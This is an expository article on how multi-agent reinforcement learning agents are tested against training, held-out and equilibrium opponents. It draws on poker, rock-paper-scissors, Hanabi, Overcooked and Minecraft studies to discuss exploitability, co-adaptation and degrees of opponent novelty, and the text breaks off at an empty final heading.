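# Testing Learned Agents on Opponents They Have Not Met: Training, Held-out and Equilibrium Opponents

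## Games, opponents and best responses

Multi-agent reinforcement learning produces game-playing programs by trial and error. A program, or agent, plays many games against other agents, and a training procedure shifts it towards the choices that earned more. During training, the agent meets only the opponents its designers supply. It may learn to work out how any opponent plays and respond accordingly, or it may learn responses that work only against those opponents. Its training score can look the same in both cases.

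An early experiment suggests that a poker program that beats every opponent it trained with may still lose to a new one. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built programs for two-player Texas Hold'em, each designed to beat one particular opponent. They typically recorded about five million hands of the target's play, fitted a model to its habits and computed the most profitable reply to the model. One target was A60, a weak program left over from a failed project. The counter-program built for it won 2.17 small bets per hand (the small bet is the fixed stake in the early betting rounds). A player who folds every hand loses 0.75. The same counter-program lost to each of seven other programs, by between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets per hand. The six counter-programs designed for other targets each beat their own target, but all six lost to A60.

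The clearest exceptions involved closely related targets. Two of them, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The program built to beat S1399 also won 75 a hand against S1239, though S1239's own counter-program won 106. It is therefore an open question how different an opponent has to be to count as new.

### The opponent as part of the task

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it may take past play into account. In a card game, the situation is what the player can see: their own cards, any public cards and the bets so far. Game theorists call this an information set because it groups all the deals the player cannot tell apart.

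In a single-player task, such as escaping a maze, the environment alone determines what follows each action, but in a game the other player's policy also matters. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced a software library of games for research, notes that no agent can maximise its return in isolation, because the return depends on every player's policy. If the opponent's policy is fixed, however, the game becomes a single-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). The agent can then treat the opponent's choices as part of the environment, like the shuffle of a deck.

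The problem an agent solves is specific to its opponent. In *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), the probabilities of what happens next and of what the agent observes next both depend on the opponent. For example, betting on a worthless hand makes money against a player who folds too often but loses money against one who never folds, even with the same cards and rules. Changing the opponent therefore changes the task, and *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) describes a pool of opponents as a distribution over related tasks.

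A stationary opponent acts with the same probabilities in the same situation in every hand or round, whatever happened in earlier ones. An adaptive opponent changes its play during a session in response to the other player. Some opponents are neither, such as one of the Kuhn poker opponents that Murgoci and colleagues wrote, which switches between wild betting and constant folding every 50 hands regardless of what the other player does.

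Poker research has relied heavily on stationary opponents. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) calls this assumption unrealistic but makes it anyway, because modelling an opponent that learns is hard even in very small games. Against an adaptive opponent, the agent's earlier play affects what it faces later. The problem still reduces to a single-agent one, but only if one treats the whole session as a single long game, in which a program that adapts by a fixed rule is itself a fixed policy.

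### Best responses in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Both players choose at the same time. The winner of a round scores 1, the loser scores −1, and a tie scores 0. In the repeated version, a match lasts 1,000 rounds. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the repeated game into a test for learning agents by collecting 43 programs from two contests that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each program can use the full record of the current match but gets no other clue to its opponent's identity. Some are deliberately simple. One always plays rock, one takes its moves from the digits of pi, and one plays whatever beats its opponent's previous move.

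A best response is a policy that earns the most on average against a given opponent. If u₁(σ₁, σ₂) is player 1's average payoff when the players use policies σ₁ and σ₂, then a best response to σ₂ is any σ₁ that maximises u₁(σ₁, σ₂). The maximum is the best-response ceiling, the highest average payoff any agent could earn against that opponent.

Another of the 43 programs plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it scores an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round against this program. Scissors averages 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and paper averages 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The best response is to play rock every time, which gives a ceiling of 400 points a match.

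Always-rock, however, loses all 1,000 rounds to always-paper. Always-paper loses in turn to always-scissors, and always-scissors loses to always-rock, so each strategy is a best response to the one it beats. Lanctot and colleagues measured an average of −610 points a match for always-rock against the whole population of 43.

The uniform mixture, which plays each move a third of the time at random, escapes the circle at a price. Whatever the opponent plays, the mixture ties a third of the time, wins a third and loses a third:

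⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0

The uniform mixture breaks even on average against every single move, so it also breaks even against any mixture or sequence of moves, including those chosen by an adaptive program. It therefore gains nothing on average against an opponent that always plays rock, even though playing paper would win 1,000 points from that opponent.

Adaptation works well against fallible opponents. Greenberg, the program that won the second contest, averages 288 points a match against the population. Yet no adaptive policy is best against everyone. The program that beats its opponent's previous move wins nearly every round against always-rock. But an opponent who knows this rule and has just played rock can expect paper and play scissors, then expect rock and play paper, and win nearly every round by continuing this way. If a policy departs from playing each move with probability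 one third in any round, an opponent who can predict the departure can exploit it.

### Equilibrium, value and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player game, this means each policy is a best response to the other. Rock-paper-scissors is in equilibrium when both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

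In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game give player 1 the same average payoff, called the value of the game, v₁. Player 2's value is v₂ = −v₁. A player who uses an equilibrium policy earns at least their value on average against any opponent. With more players, or with interests that partly coincide, this guarantee no longer holds. Lanctot and colleagues cite the board game Diplomacy as a case with no clear definition of an optimal strategy.

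Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. For player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game, Johanson and colleagues define it as

ex(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of [v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)]

Exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, so exploitability per round is 1 for always-rock, 0.4 for the 20/20/60 program, and 0 for the uniform mixture.

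Many games treat the two seats differently, and researchers then often average over them. Let b₁ be player 1's best response to σ₂, and b₂ player 2's best response to σ₁. The two shortfalls are v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂) and v₂ − u₂(b₁, σ₂). In the sum the values cancel, because v₁ + v₂ = 0, and each loss reappears as the other player's gain:

NashConv = u₁(b₁, σ₂) + u₂(σ₁, b₂)

*OpenSpiel* reports half of this sum as exploitability. Computing it requires two best responses but not the game's value. Some papers report the full sum and others report half, and this factor of two is easy to miss when comparing them.

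Exploitability measures only the worst case. As Timbers and colleagues observe, a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Southey and colleagues call equilibrium play pessimistic because it prepares for an optimal opponent, while real players, human or machine, have weaknesses that an agent could exploit to win more than the value of the game. But a best response to those weaknesses is usually exploitable itself, as always playing rock is in rock-paper-scissors. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) treats this tension between safety and exploitation as the central problem for an adaptive poker agent.

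### Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em

Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree, which is infeasible for two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em because it has roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Much of the evidence on learned opponents therefore comes from two small poker games, in which a computer can calculate every equilibrium value and the highest score possible against any given opponent.

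Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* uses a deck of three cards, which later authors usually label jack, queen and king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. The players then take turns to bet one more chip or pass, and only five betting sequences are possible.

| First player | Second player | First player again | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
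| pass | bet | pass | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 |

The game has six possible deals and thirty possible plays. Its value to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand, because acting first is a disadvantage. The second player has only one equilibrium policy, which is to always bet or call with the king, call a bet with the queen one time in three, and bluff with the jack one time in three after a pass.

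The second player bluffs at the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for the first player. Suppose the first player has passed with a queen and faces a bet. The bettor holds either a king, which always bets, or a jack, which bets a third of the time, so three bets in four come from a king. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1 chip. Folding also loses 1 chip. The first player would do better by calling if the second player bluffed more often, and by folding if the second player bluffed less often.

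The first player, by contrast, has a family of equilibrium policies. It may bet the king at the start with any probability γ, as long as it bets the jack with probability γ/3 and calls with the queen with probability γ/3 + 1/3.

Safe play can win much less than the best response, even here. One of the opponents that Murgoci and colleagues use never bets and folds to every bet. The best response is to bet every hand, which wins the opponent's opening chip each time, so the most a player can win is 1 chip a hand. The equilibrium policy in the second seat wins 0.22 chips a hand.

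Leduc Hold'em, which Southey and colleagues designed to keep more of the strategy of full poker, uses a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card. A round of betting follows, then a single public card, then a second round of betting. A player may fold, call (match the other's stake) or raise. Each round allows at most two bets, of 2 chips each in the first round and 4 in the second, so a player can lose at most 13 chips in a hand. At the showdown, a private card that pairs the public card wins. If neither card does, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

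Caen and colleagues count 936 information sets in the game, and Murgoci and colleagues put its value at about −0.0856 chips a hand for the player who acts first. Researchers still use it regularly. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), for example, includes it among the games for testing language models.

Leduc is a small game, but learning to play it safely is not easy. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on it for 100,000 hands with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and computed a NashConv of 4.78. A player who picks legal actions at random scores 4.74, so by this measure the trained agent was slightly worse than random play. The random player's score can also be used to check the definitions. Half of 4.74 is 2.37, and Murgoci and colleagues, working separately, found a best-response ceiling of 2.375 against random play. The two figures should agree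 because the game's value averages zero when players take each seat equally often, and the ceiling against a policy then equals its exploitability.

### Self-play

The easiest training opponent to obtain is the agent itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe self-play as training in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one copy's policy is frozen while the other learns to beat it, and then the roles swap. The same paper notes the well-known drawback that agents overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier versions.

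In rock-paper-scissors, a learner trained against a frozen copy that always plays rock learns to always play paper. If that learner is then frozen as the next opponent, its successor learns to always play scissors, and the one after that learns to always play rock. Every learner has a perfect score against its training opponent, but none is stronger overall than the copy that started the cycle.

The usual remedy is to train the agent against its old versions as well as its latest one. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In fictitious play, an older method, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, this moves the average towards playing each option equally often.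 These methods widen the range of opponents, but all the opponents still descend from the same agent. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* reports policies that do well against the opponents they trained with but fail against others whose training differed only in its random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

### Three kinds of test opponent

Researchers can test a learned agent against three kinds of opponent. Matches against its training opponents measure how well it learned the tasks it practised. Matches against opponents it never met in training measure how much of that skill carries over. Matches against an equilibrium strategy measure whether it can at least break even against sound play, though this result can overstate its skill, since always playing rock also breaks even against the uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors. Murgoci and colleagues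 tested their Leduc agent against all three kinds, using eight hand-written training opponents, twelve more that they kept out of training, and an equilibrium policy that they computed for the tests.

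## What counts as a new opponent

An opponent can be new to an agent in several ways, and success against one kind of new opponent is weak evidence of success against the others. The table lists five kinds, ordered from most to least like the training opponents, with examples from repeated rock-paper-scissors. A generator is whatever produces the opponents in a pool, such as a training method, a formula or a group of programmers.

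| Degree of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| A new match against a known opponent | Another 1,000 rounds against the program that plays rock 20%, paper 20% and scissors 60% of the time |
| A new pairing of known agents | Two contest programs that have each played many others but never each other |
| A new agent from the same generator | A program that plays 50/25/25, when the training opponents were other fixed mixtures drawn at random |
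| A new agent from a different generator | Greenberg, the contest winner, when the training opponents were all fixed mixtures |
| An opponent that learns during play or trains against the agent | A program that practises against the agent until it can beat it |

A more novel opponent is not always a harder one. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They trained agents with partners produced by reinforcement learning, then tested them with hand-written partners. One family of hand-written partners can cook and deliver unaided. In one kitchen, an agent acting at random scored 40 with these partners, the same as the two trained agents. Partners from another family achieve little without help, and all three agents scored 0 with them in the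 same kitchen. The trained agents had met neither family, so novelty cannot explain the difference.

### Agents as nodes, matches as edges

*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) describes novelty with an agent-interaction graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that have played each other. The learner sees part of the graph in training, and the test adds to it. Suppose Alice has played Emily, Emily has played Gimli, and Gimli has played Bob. A match between Alice and Bob adds an edge between existing nodes, and success on such matches is weak generalisation. If Charlie and Davis were not in training, a match between them adds two nodes and an edge, and success there is strong generalisation. The learner may first see a few matches in which Charlie or Davis plays Alice or Bob.

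The graph is useful because the results of some matches can help predict others. In an example from a companion paper, *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs* (2018), Alice regularly beats Bob and Bob regularly beats Charlie, so a learner can guess that Alice would beat Charlie without knowing how either plays. Testing on a random share of all matches would reward that guess. The guess can be wrong, since always-rock beats always-scissors and always-scissors beats always-paper, but always-rock loses to always-paper.

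The two papers define "weak" generalisation differently. The companion paper has three levels: weak for another match between agents that have already met, intermediate for a new pairing, and strong for new agents. *Learning Policy Representations* leaves out repeat matches and uses "weak" for a new pairing.

An agent that trains against a pool has usually met every opponent in it, so new pairings matter mostly to someone studying a whole population. They can also arise when agents train in small groups. In one of Grover and colleagues' experiments, each "speaker" agent learned to communicate with only two "listener" agents, so any other listener in the training population would be a new partner for that speaker.

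### The RoboSumo test

Grover and colleagues' main experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because its networks had only two hidden layers of about a hundred units. The researchers trained 25 agents to control four-legged robots in RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling ring. Some agents learned by self-play and others in pairs. Each of the 300 possible pairs of agents then played ten matches, for a total of 3,000.

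A neural network learned to turn the record of an agent's play in a match into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers meant to capture how the agent plays. The imitation method trained the embedding to help a second network reproduce the agent's actions in a different match. The identification method pulled embeddings of the same agent together and pushed embeddings of different agents apart. The hybrid method did both. A classifier then predicted a win, a loss or a draw from two agents' embeddings.

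The weak test used about 60% of the pairs for training and the rest for tuning and testing. The strong test used 15 agents for training, 5 for tuning and 5 for testing.

| Embedding | New pairings (weak) | New agents (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Identification | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Accuracy fell for every method, and the hybrid went from best to joint last. However, five test agents make only ten pairs and 100 matches, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.56 is four matches. The networks also had less training data in the strong test, with 105 pairs from 15 agents compared with about 180 pairs in the weak test. Some of the fall may come from the smaller training set and not from the unfamiliar agents.

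These figures also measure how well a program predicts matches, which is a different skill from winning them. In a separate test, Grover and colleagues trained new wrestlers against five of the 25 agents and tested them against five others. Every new wrestler won almost 100% of its matches against the training opponents and fewer against the held-out ones. Wrestlers that received the opponent's embedding as an extra input did better against the held-out opponents than those without it. All 25 agents had similar training, so the held-out opponents were new agents produced by the same process as the training opponents.

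### The same levels applied to rewards

Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured returns, the rewards a player earns, at both levels. In each of four small games, they prepared ten opponents, five for training and five for testing. They measured returns against the training opponents in the weak test, using "weak" in the companion paper's sense, and against the test opponents in the strong test.

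One study compared three ways of giving an agent a summary of its opponent: Grover and colleagues' embedding; OMDDPG, which also used the opponent's observations and actions; and SMA2C, which used only the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. OMDDPG beat SMA2C on the weak test in all four games. On the strong test, OMDDPG and the Grover embedding overfitted and did poorly in two games.

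In both of those games, a speaker sends messages about colours and a listener has to act on them. The test opponents used different messages for the colours than the training opponents did, so an agent that had memorised the training opponents' codes would misread them. Papoudakis and Albrecht report no such failure in the other two games, where the opponents differed only in the starting values of their networks.

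When run without its reward and end-of-episode signals, SMA2C did about as well as before against the training opponents in all four games, but worse against new opponents in the two communication games. A plausible reason is that the agent needs feedback to work out a new code but not to recognise a familiar one.

### Same generator or a different one

A generator can be as simple as a formula. Caen and colleagues made their poker opponents by distorting an equilibrium policy for Leduc Hold'em. Wherever the equilibrium mixes several actions, they changed the log-odds ℓₐ of each action a (a rescaled form of its probability):

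ℓ′ₐ = ℓₐ + w·f(a) + ηₐ

Here f sets the direction of the bias, such as towards raising, w sets its strength between 0 and 1, and ηₐ is random noise. The 50 training opponents have strengths across the whole range. The 12 test opponents have fresh noise and a strength of either 0.35 or 0.70. The agent never trained against these 12, but the same formula generated them and training had covered both strengths.

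Jing and colleagues changed the generator by training with learned partners and testing with hand-coded ones. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also includes hand-coded test partners built independently of any training population. One is a stubborn tit-for-tat player that matches its partner's action only when that action is in a particular set.

*PACT* (2025) tests agents with teammates that learned under reward settings no training teammate had used, and it calls these teammates out-of-distribution. Their generator is new if "generator" includes the reward settings, but not if it means only the training procedure.

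Papers also use "in-distribution" in two senses. Murgoci and colleagues use it for the hand-written opponents their agent trained against. Jing and colleagues, in an appendix, use it for held-out partners that came from the same reinforcement-learning methods as the training partners. The second sense is closer to the usual one in machine learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines generalisation as performance on unseen data from the training distribution. An agent that had only memorised its training opponents would do well on Murgoci and colleagues' in-distribution test but could fail Jing and colleagues' test.

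The term "out-of-distribution" is no more reliable. Murgoci and colleagues apply it to their twelve held-out opponents, but the training and held-out opponents were both written by hand, so the same process arguably produced both. "Held-out" is safer because it means only that the agent never trained against the opponent.

### Opponents that learn

Most of these studies test agents against opponents that do not learn. Jing and colleagues keep each partner's policy fixed so that any improvement during a session must come from the agent. Papoudakis and Albrecht leave to future work opponents that learn alongside the agent or try to deceive it. Murgoci and colleagues include some adaptive opponents in training. These are earlier versions of the agent with frozen networks, but they can see the history of the session and so may adjust their play.

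An opponent that trains against the finished agent is a more demanding test, because it can learn to exploit that agent's weaknesses. Evaluators can't add this opponent to a pool beforehand, because what it learns depends on the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, with enough training, the opponent approaches the best response to the agent, and its winnings then measure the agent's exploitability.

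### New games and maps

A new opponent is also different from a new game. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the card game Hanabi, then tested them on Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and a harder Hanabi. "Out-of-distribution" in their paper, *MARSHAL*, therefore refers to new games.

When the opponent and the surroundings both change, either could cause a low score. Jing and colleagues therefore test agents with new partners in familiar kitchens and, separately, with new partners in new kitchens. Neither test pairs familiar partners with new kitchens, so the effect of a new kitchen alone remains unknown.

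A new opponent is harder to distinguish from a new game in action games. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), an agent controls Aloy, the heroine of Horizon Forbidden West. It trained against one enemy at a time from a set of 19. The researchers tested it against three unseen enemies and, separately, against two enemies at once. Fighting two enemies is a new game even if both are familiar, because the number of players has changed. One of the unseen enemies flies, which none of the 19 can do, so it adds new possible moves to the game as well as a new policy.

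### Hard cases

Running the same policy with a new random seed gives a new match against the same opponent, because the seed changes only the policy's random choices. Training again with a new seed, however, produces a different policy, and so a new agent from the same generator.

Agents can score much lower with partners trained from a different seed. In Hanabi, a cooperative game with a top score of 25, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, agents trained with a method called Other-Play averaged 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 when the three players came from different training runs. They averaged 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players.

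How much the seed matters depends on the training method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) found that an agent trained with SAD coordinated with itself but not with any other SAD agent. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), agents trained with R2D2 also did much worse with partners from other seeds, while R3D2 agents did about as well with such partners as with themselves.

A later checkpoint is a copy saved further along the same training run. It is also a new policy from the same generator, but it may resemble the training opponent more closely than an agent from another seed does. The poker programs S1239 and S1399 are a similar case, and the counter-program built for S1399 also beat S1239.

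It is similarly unclear whether making a search program stronger creates a new opponent. *MAGE* (2026) tested agents against a tic-tac-toe search program at two strengths. An agent trained against a single opponent did slightly better against the weaker version than one trained against several, but the agent trained against several reached a 100% success rate faster against the stronger version. Checkpoints can add variety to a training pool, but a held-out checkpoint is a mild test if training included neighbouring checkpoints from the same run.

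Whether a mixture of two training opponents counts as a new opponent depends on when the draw takes place. Suppose an agent has trained against always-rock and always-paper. If a coin toss before the match decides which of them plays all 1,000 rounds, the agent faces a known opponent. It can work out which one from the opening round and win nearly every round after that. If the opponent instead tosses a coin before every round, it is playing a new policy, and the agent can't score as highly. Paper wins half the rounds and ties the other half, for an average of 0.5 points a round. Scissors averages 0 and rock −0.5, so no agent can average more than 500 points a match.

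Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, study mixtures from which the opponent's policy is drawn once, before play starts. They prove that in a game with a single state, the value of an action against a mixture is the weighted average of its values against the policies in it. In longer games this is only an approximation, because the agent can learn during play which policy it faces. They tested their method on 860 mixtures in a simple soccer game. All 860 combined the same five known policies, so the test varied the odds of meeting each policy but added no new ones.

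Finally, two opponents can behave differently and still have the same best response. Rock is the best response both to always-scissors and to the program that plays scissors 60% of the time. An agent that has met only always-scissors, and learned only to play rock, therefore earns the highest possible average against the other program, 0.4 a round, without using any information about how that program plays.

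Opponents who play almost identically can also require different responses. In Kuhn poker, a first player holding a queen should call a second player who bluffs slightly more often than the equilibrium rate, but fold to one who bluffs slightly less often.

Jing and colleagues measured novelty by the Hamming distance, which counts the choices on which two policies differ. Their hand-written partners were far from the learned ones, and they took this as confirmation that an agent would have to infer how its new partner plays. The rock example shows that a large distance does not imply this, which is a reason to choose test opponents by how much the best responses to them differ.

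## Scores against training opponents and what they hide

An agent that scores badly against its training opponents may never have learned to play at all, so its loss to a new opponent proves little. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 22 versions of an agent for Yokai, a cooperative game. They discarded the eleven that averaged below 5 points with their own training partners, so that a low score with a new partner would suggest poor coordination rather than a lack of basic skill.

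The training score is also the baseline for measuring how much worse an agent does against new opponents. An agent that wins 60% of its matches against them has dropped 35 percentage points if it won 95% in training, but hasn't dropped at all if it won 60%. If an agent will only ever meet the opponents it trained with, no other test is needed.

How informative the score is depends on whether the training opponents were also learning. The poker program A60 never changed, so winning 2.17 small bets a hand from it was a real achievement. In self-play, the opponent changes along with the agent, and two copies of the same agent split the wins evenly in a symmetric zero-sum game, however well they play. Self-play scores are more informative in cooperative games, because partners who share a score can only do well by playing well together, though they may play well only with each other.

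### Co-adaptation

Agents that learn together adjust to each other's habits, including arbitrary ones. This is called co-adaptation, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates it with a game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn points only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random, and one happens to pick lever 3 slightly more often than the other levers. Its partner then scores slightly more with lever 3 than with any other lever, so training shifts the partner towards lever 3. The first agent now scores more with lever 3 too, and the preference grows until both always choose it. They then score 1 point every time, the most the game allows. But a second training run could just as easily settle on lever 7, which is equally good.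 Agents from the two runs would each have a perfect training score but would score nothing when paired with each other. With nine equally good levers, two separately trained agents match only one time in nine.

In Hanabi, agents learn arbitrary meanings for hints, and these can differ between training runs. The same paper describes an agent that hints at one colour to tell its partner to discard their first card, while an agent from another run takes that hint as an instruction to play its second card. Twelve agents trained with the SAD method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other.

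Rivals can co-adapt too. One agent learns to exploit a weakness in the other's current play, the other learns a defence, and the first looks for a new tactic. Skills that neither needs against the other, such as punishing aimless play, earn no reward, so nothing in training preserves them. Both agents can become worse against other opponents while staying evenly matched with each other.

### Territory Paint Wars

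*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a collapse of this kind. In the game, two agents, Pink and Green, move around a 10-by-10 grid and claim each tile they step on. An agent can also spend a move locking its current tile so that the opponent can never take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Pink and Green trained against each other with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Singh periodically tested Pink against a fixed opponent that moved at random.

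Pink won 73.5% of its matches against the random player after 8,000 games, or episodes, but 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against Green stayed near 50% throughout, so anyone watching only the self-play results would have missed this drop.

Singh attributes the collapse to co-adaptation, but the win rates alone cannot establish this. If training had become unstable and both agents had forgotten how to play, they would also have stayed level with each other. Playing the later Pink against the earlier Green would help separate the two explanations. The collapse was seen in only one run of one game.

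Singh describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies, but it cannot be one if only winning counts. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would win at least as often as it lost against any opponent, including a random one. However, the training reward also gave 0.5 for each newly locked tile, a bonus both agents could collect. They may therefore have come close to an equilibrium under that reward while playing the actual game badly.

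To fix this, Singh replaced Green with the random player in 20% of training games. Ten agents trained this way won an average of 77.1% of their matches against the random player, with individual results from 55.7% to 93.9%. Because the random player was now a training opponent, this result shows that the agents learned to beat it, but is only weak evidence of how they would do against other opponents.

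A high self-play win rate can also mislead. In another run, Singh left the network's inputs unscaled. By episode 8,400, Pink was winning 97–100% of its recent games against Green, but at the end of training Pink won just 12.6% of its games against the random player. Across the ten agents trained with the remedy, self-play win rate and win rate against the random player had a correlation of 0.47, which could easily be chance in a sample that small.

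### A language-model team in Minecraft

A system can overfit to a training opponent even if its neural network's weights never change. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TactiCrafter, which uses a language model to control a team of two players in Minecraft. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The model stays fixed, but after each two-minute game the system revises its notes on its own tactics, the effects of different actions and the opposing team's likely tactics.

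TactiCrafter played 20 games in a row against a copy of itself, three times in each of two contests. After every five games, one of the copies was tested against a set of scripted teams. In Mushroom War, where teams gather mushrooms in their own areas, TactiCrafter's average margin against the scripted teams improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 games of self-play. In Dash & Dine, where teams compete to grow, cook and serve food and can destroy crops the other side needs, the average margin fell from 3 points to −5.2 after 20 games.

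Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the opponent matters in each game. In Mushroom War, a team mostly needs to work quickly, which helps against any opponent. In Dash & Dine, the best plan depends on what the other team is growing and destroying, so a team's notes about one opponent can hurt it against another. Each test point is based on about 15 games, so the exact margins are uncertain.

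A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. TactiCrafter played five games against one scripted team, then a sixth against either the same team or a different one. Its average margin in the sixth game was 1.53 points against the same team and −2.84 against a different one. Every scripted team served in both roles, so differences in difficulty between teams do not explain the gap. TactiCrafter still did better against the different team than it had in its first game, when it had no notes, which suggests that some of what it learned was about Minecraft rather than the opponent. Schipper and colleagues propose clearing the notes on the opponent before a new match and keeping the notes on what actions do. These two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate in a neural network trained by self-play, because the same weights store both.

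### Joint-policy correlation

The standard way to measure co-adaptation is to swap partners between training runs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced one such measure, joint-policy correlation, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied independent learners, which treat the other player as part of the environment.

The researchers train several pairs of agents in exactly the same way, changing only the random seed. Each run produces a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. They then play every player 1 with every player 2 and enter the results in a matrix, with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2. Each entry is the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 games. The entries on the diagonal come from pairs that trained together, and all the others come from pairs that have never met. If D̄ is the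 mean of the diagonal entries and Ō the mean of the rest, the average proportional loss is

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

Suppose three runs of a cooperative game give these scores:

| | Player 2, run A | Player 2, run B | Player 2, run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Player 1, run B | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Player 1, run C | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The diagonal mean is (9 + 10 + 8) / 3 = 9. The other six entries add up to 24, so their mean is 4. The proportional loss is (9 − 4) / 9, or about 0.56, so an agent loses over half its score on average when it plays with a partner from another run. The average leaves out differences between pairs. Agents from runs A and C score 6 and 5 together, while agents from A and B score 3 and 2, so A and C have probably learned more similar habits than A and B have.

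Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to three simple games in which each agent sees only part of a grid. In Laser Tag, agents score by hitting each other with a beam. In Gathering, they collect apples, and in Pathfind, both must reach their destinations. The researchers also tested a second training method, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), in which each agent learns against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. The losses below are calculated from the published means.

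| Game and map | Independent: together | Independent: swapped | Loss | DCH: together | DCH: swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser Tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 1% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1% |

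For the small3 map, the paper reports losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match the means it reports. The other losses match, apart from rounding.

Independent learners lost more on the larger Laser Tag maps, where each agent sees a smaller share of the grid. They lost almost nothing in Gathering and Pathfind, presumably because those games require little coordination. Training agents together therefore risks co-adaptation but does not always cause it.

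The training score is a poor way to choose between methods, as the small4 row shows. Independent learners scored higher than DCH agents with their own partners, 20.15 against 18.72, but with swapped partners the DCH agents scored nearly three times as much as the independent learners.

This version of the measure does not work in zero-sum games, where the combined reward is always zero. For other games, Lanctot and colleagues describe a general version with a separate reward table for each player. But swapping partners cannot reveal a shared weakness in a symmetric zero-sum game. If Singh had trained ten pairs and every agent had become equally bad, the swapped matches would still have averaged about 50%, because every loss for one agent is a win for another. Only an opponent from outside the group, such as the random player, could have exposed the weakness.

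### What partner swapping leaves unchanged

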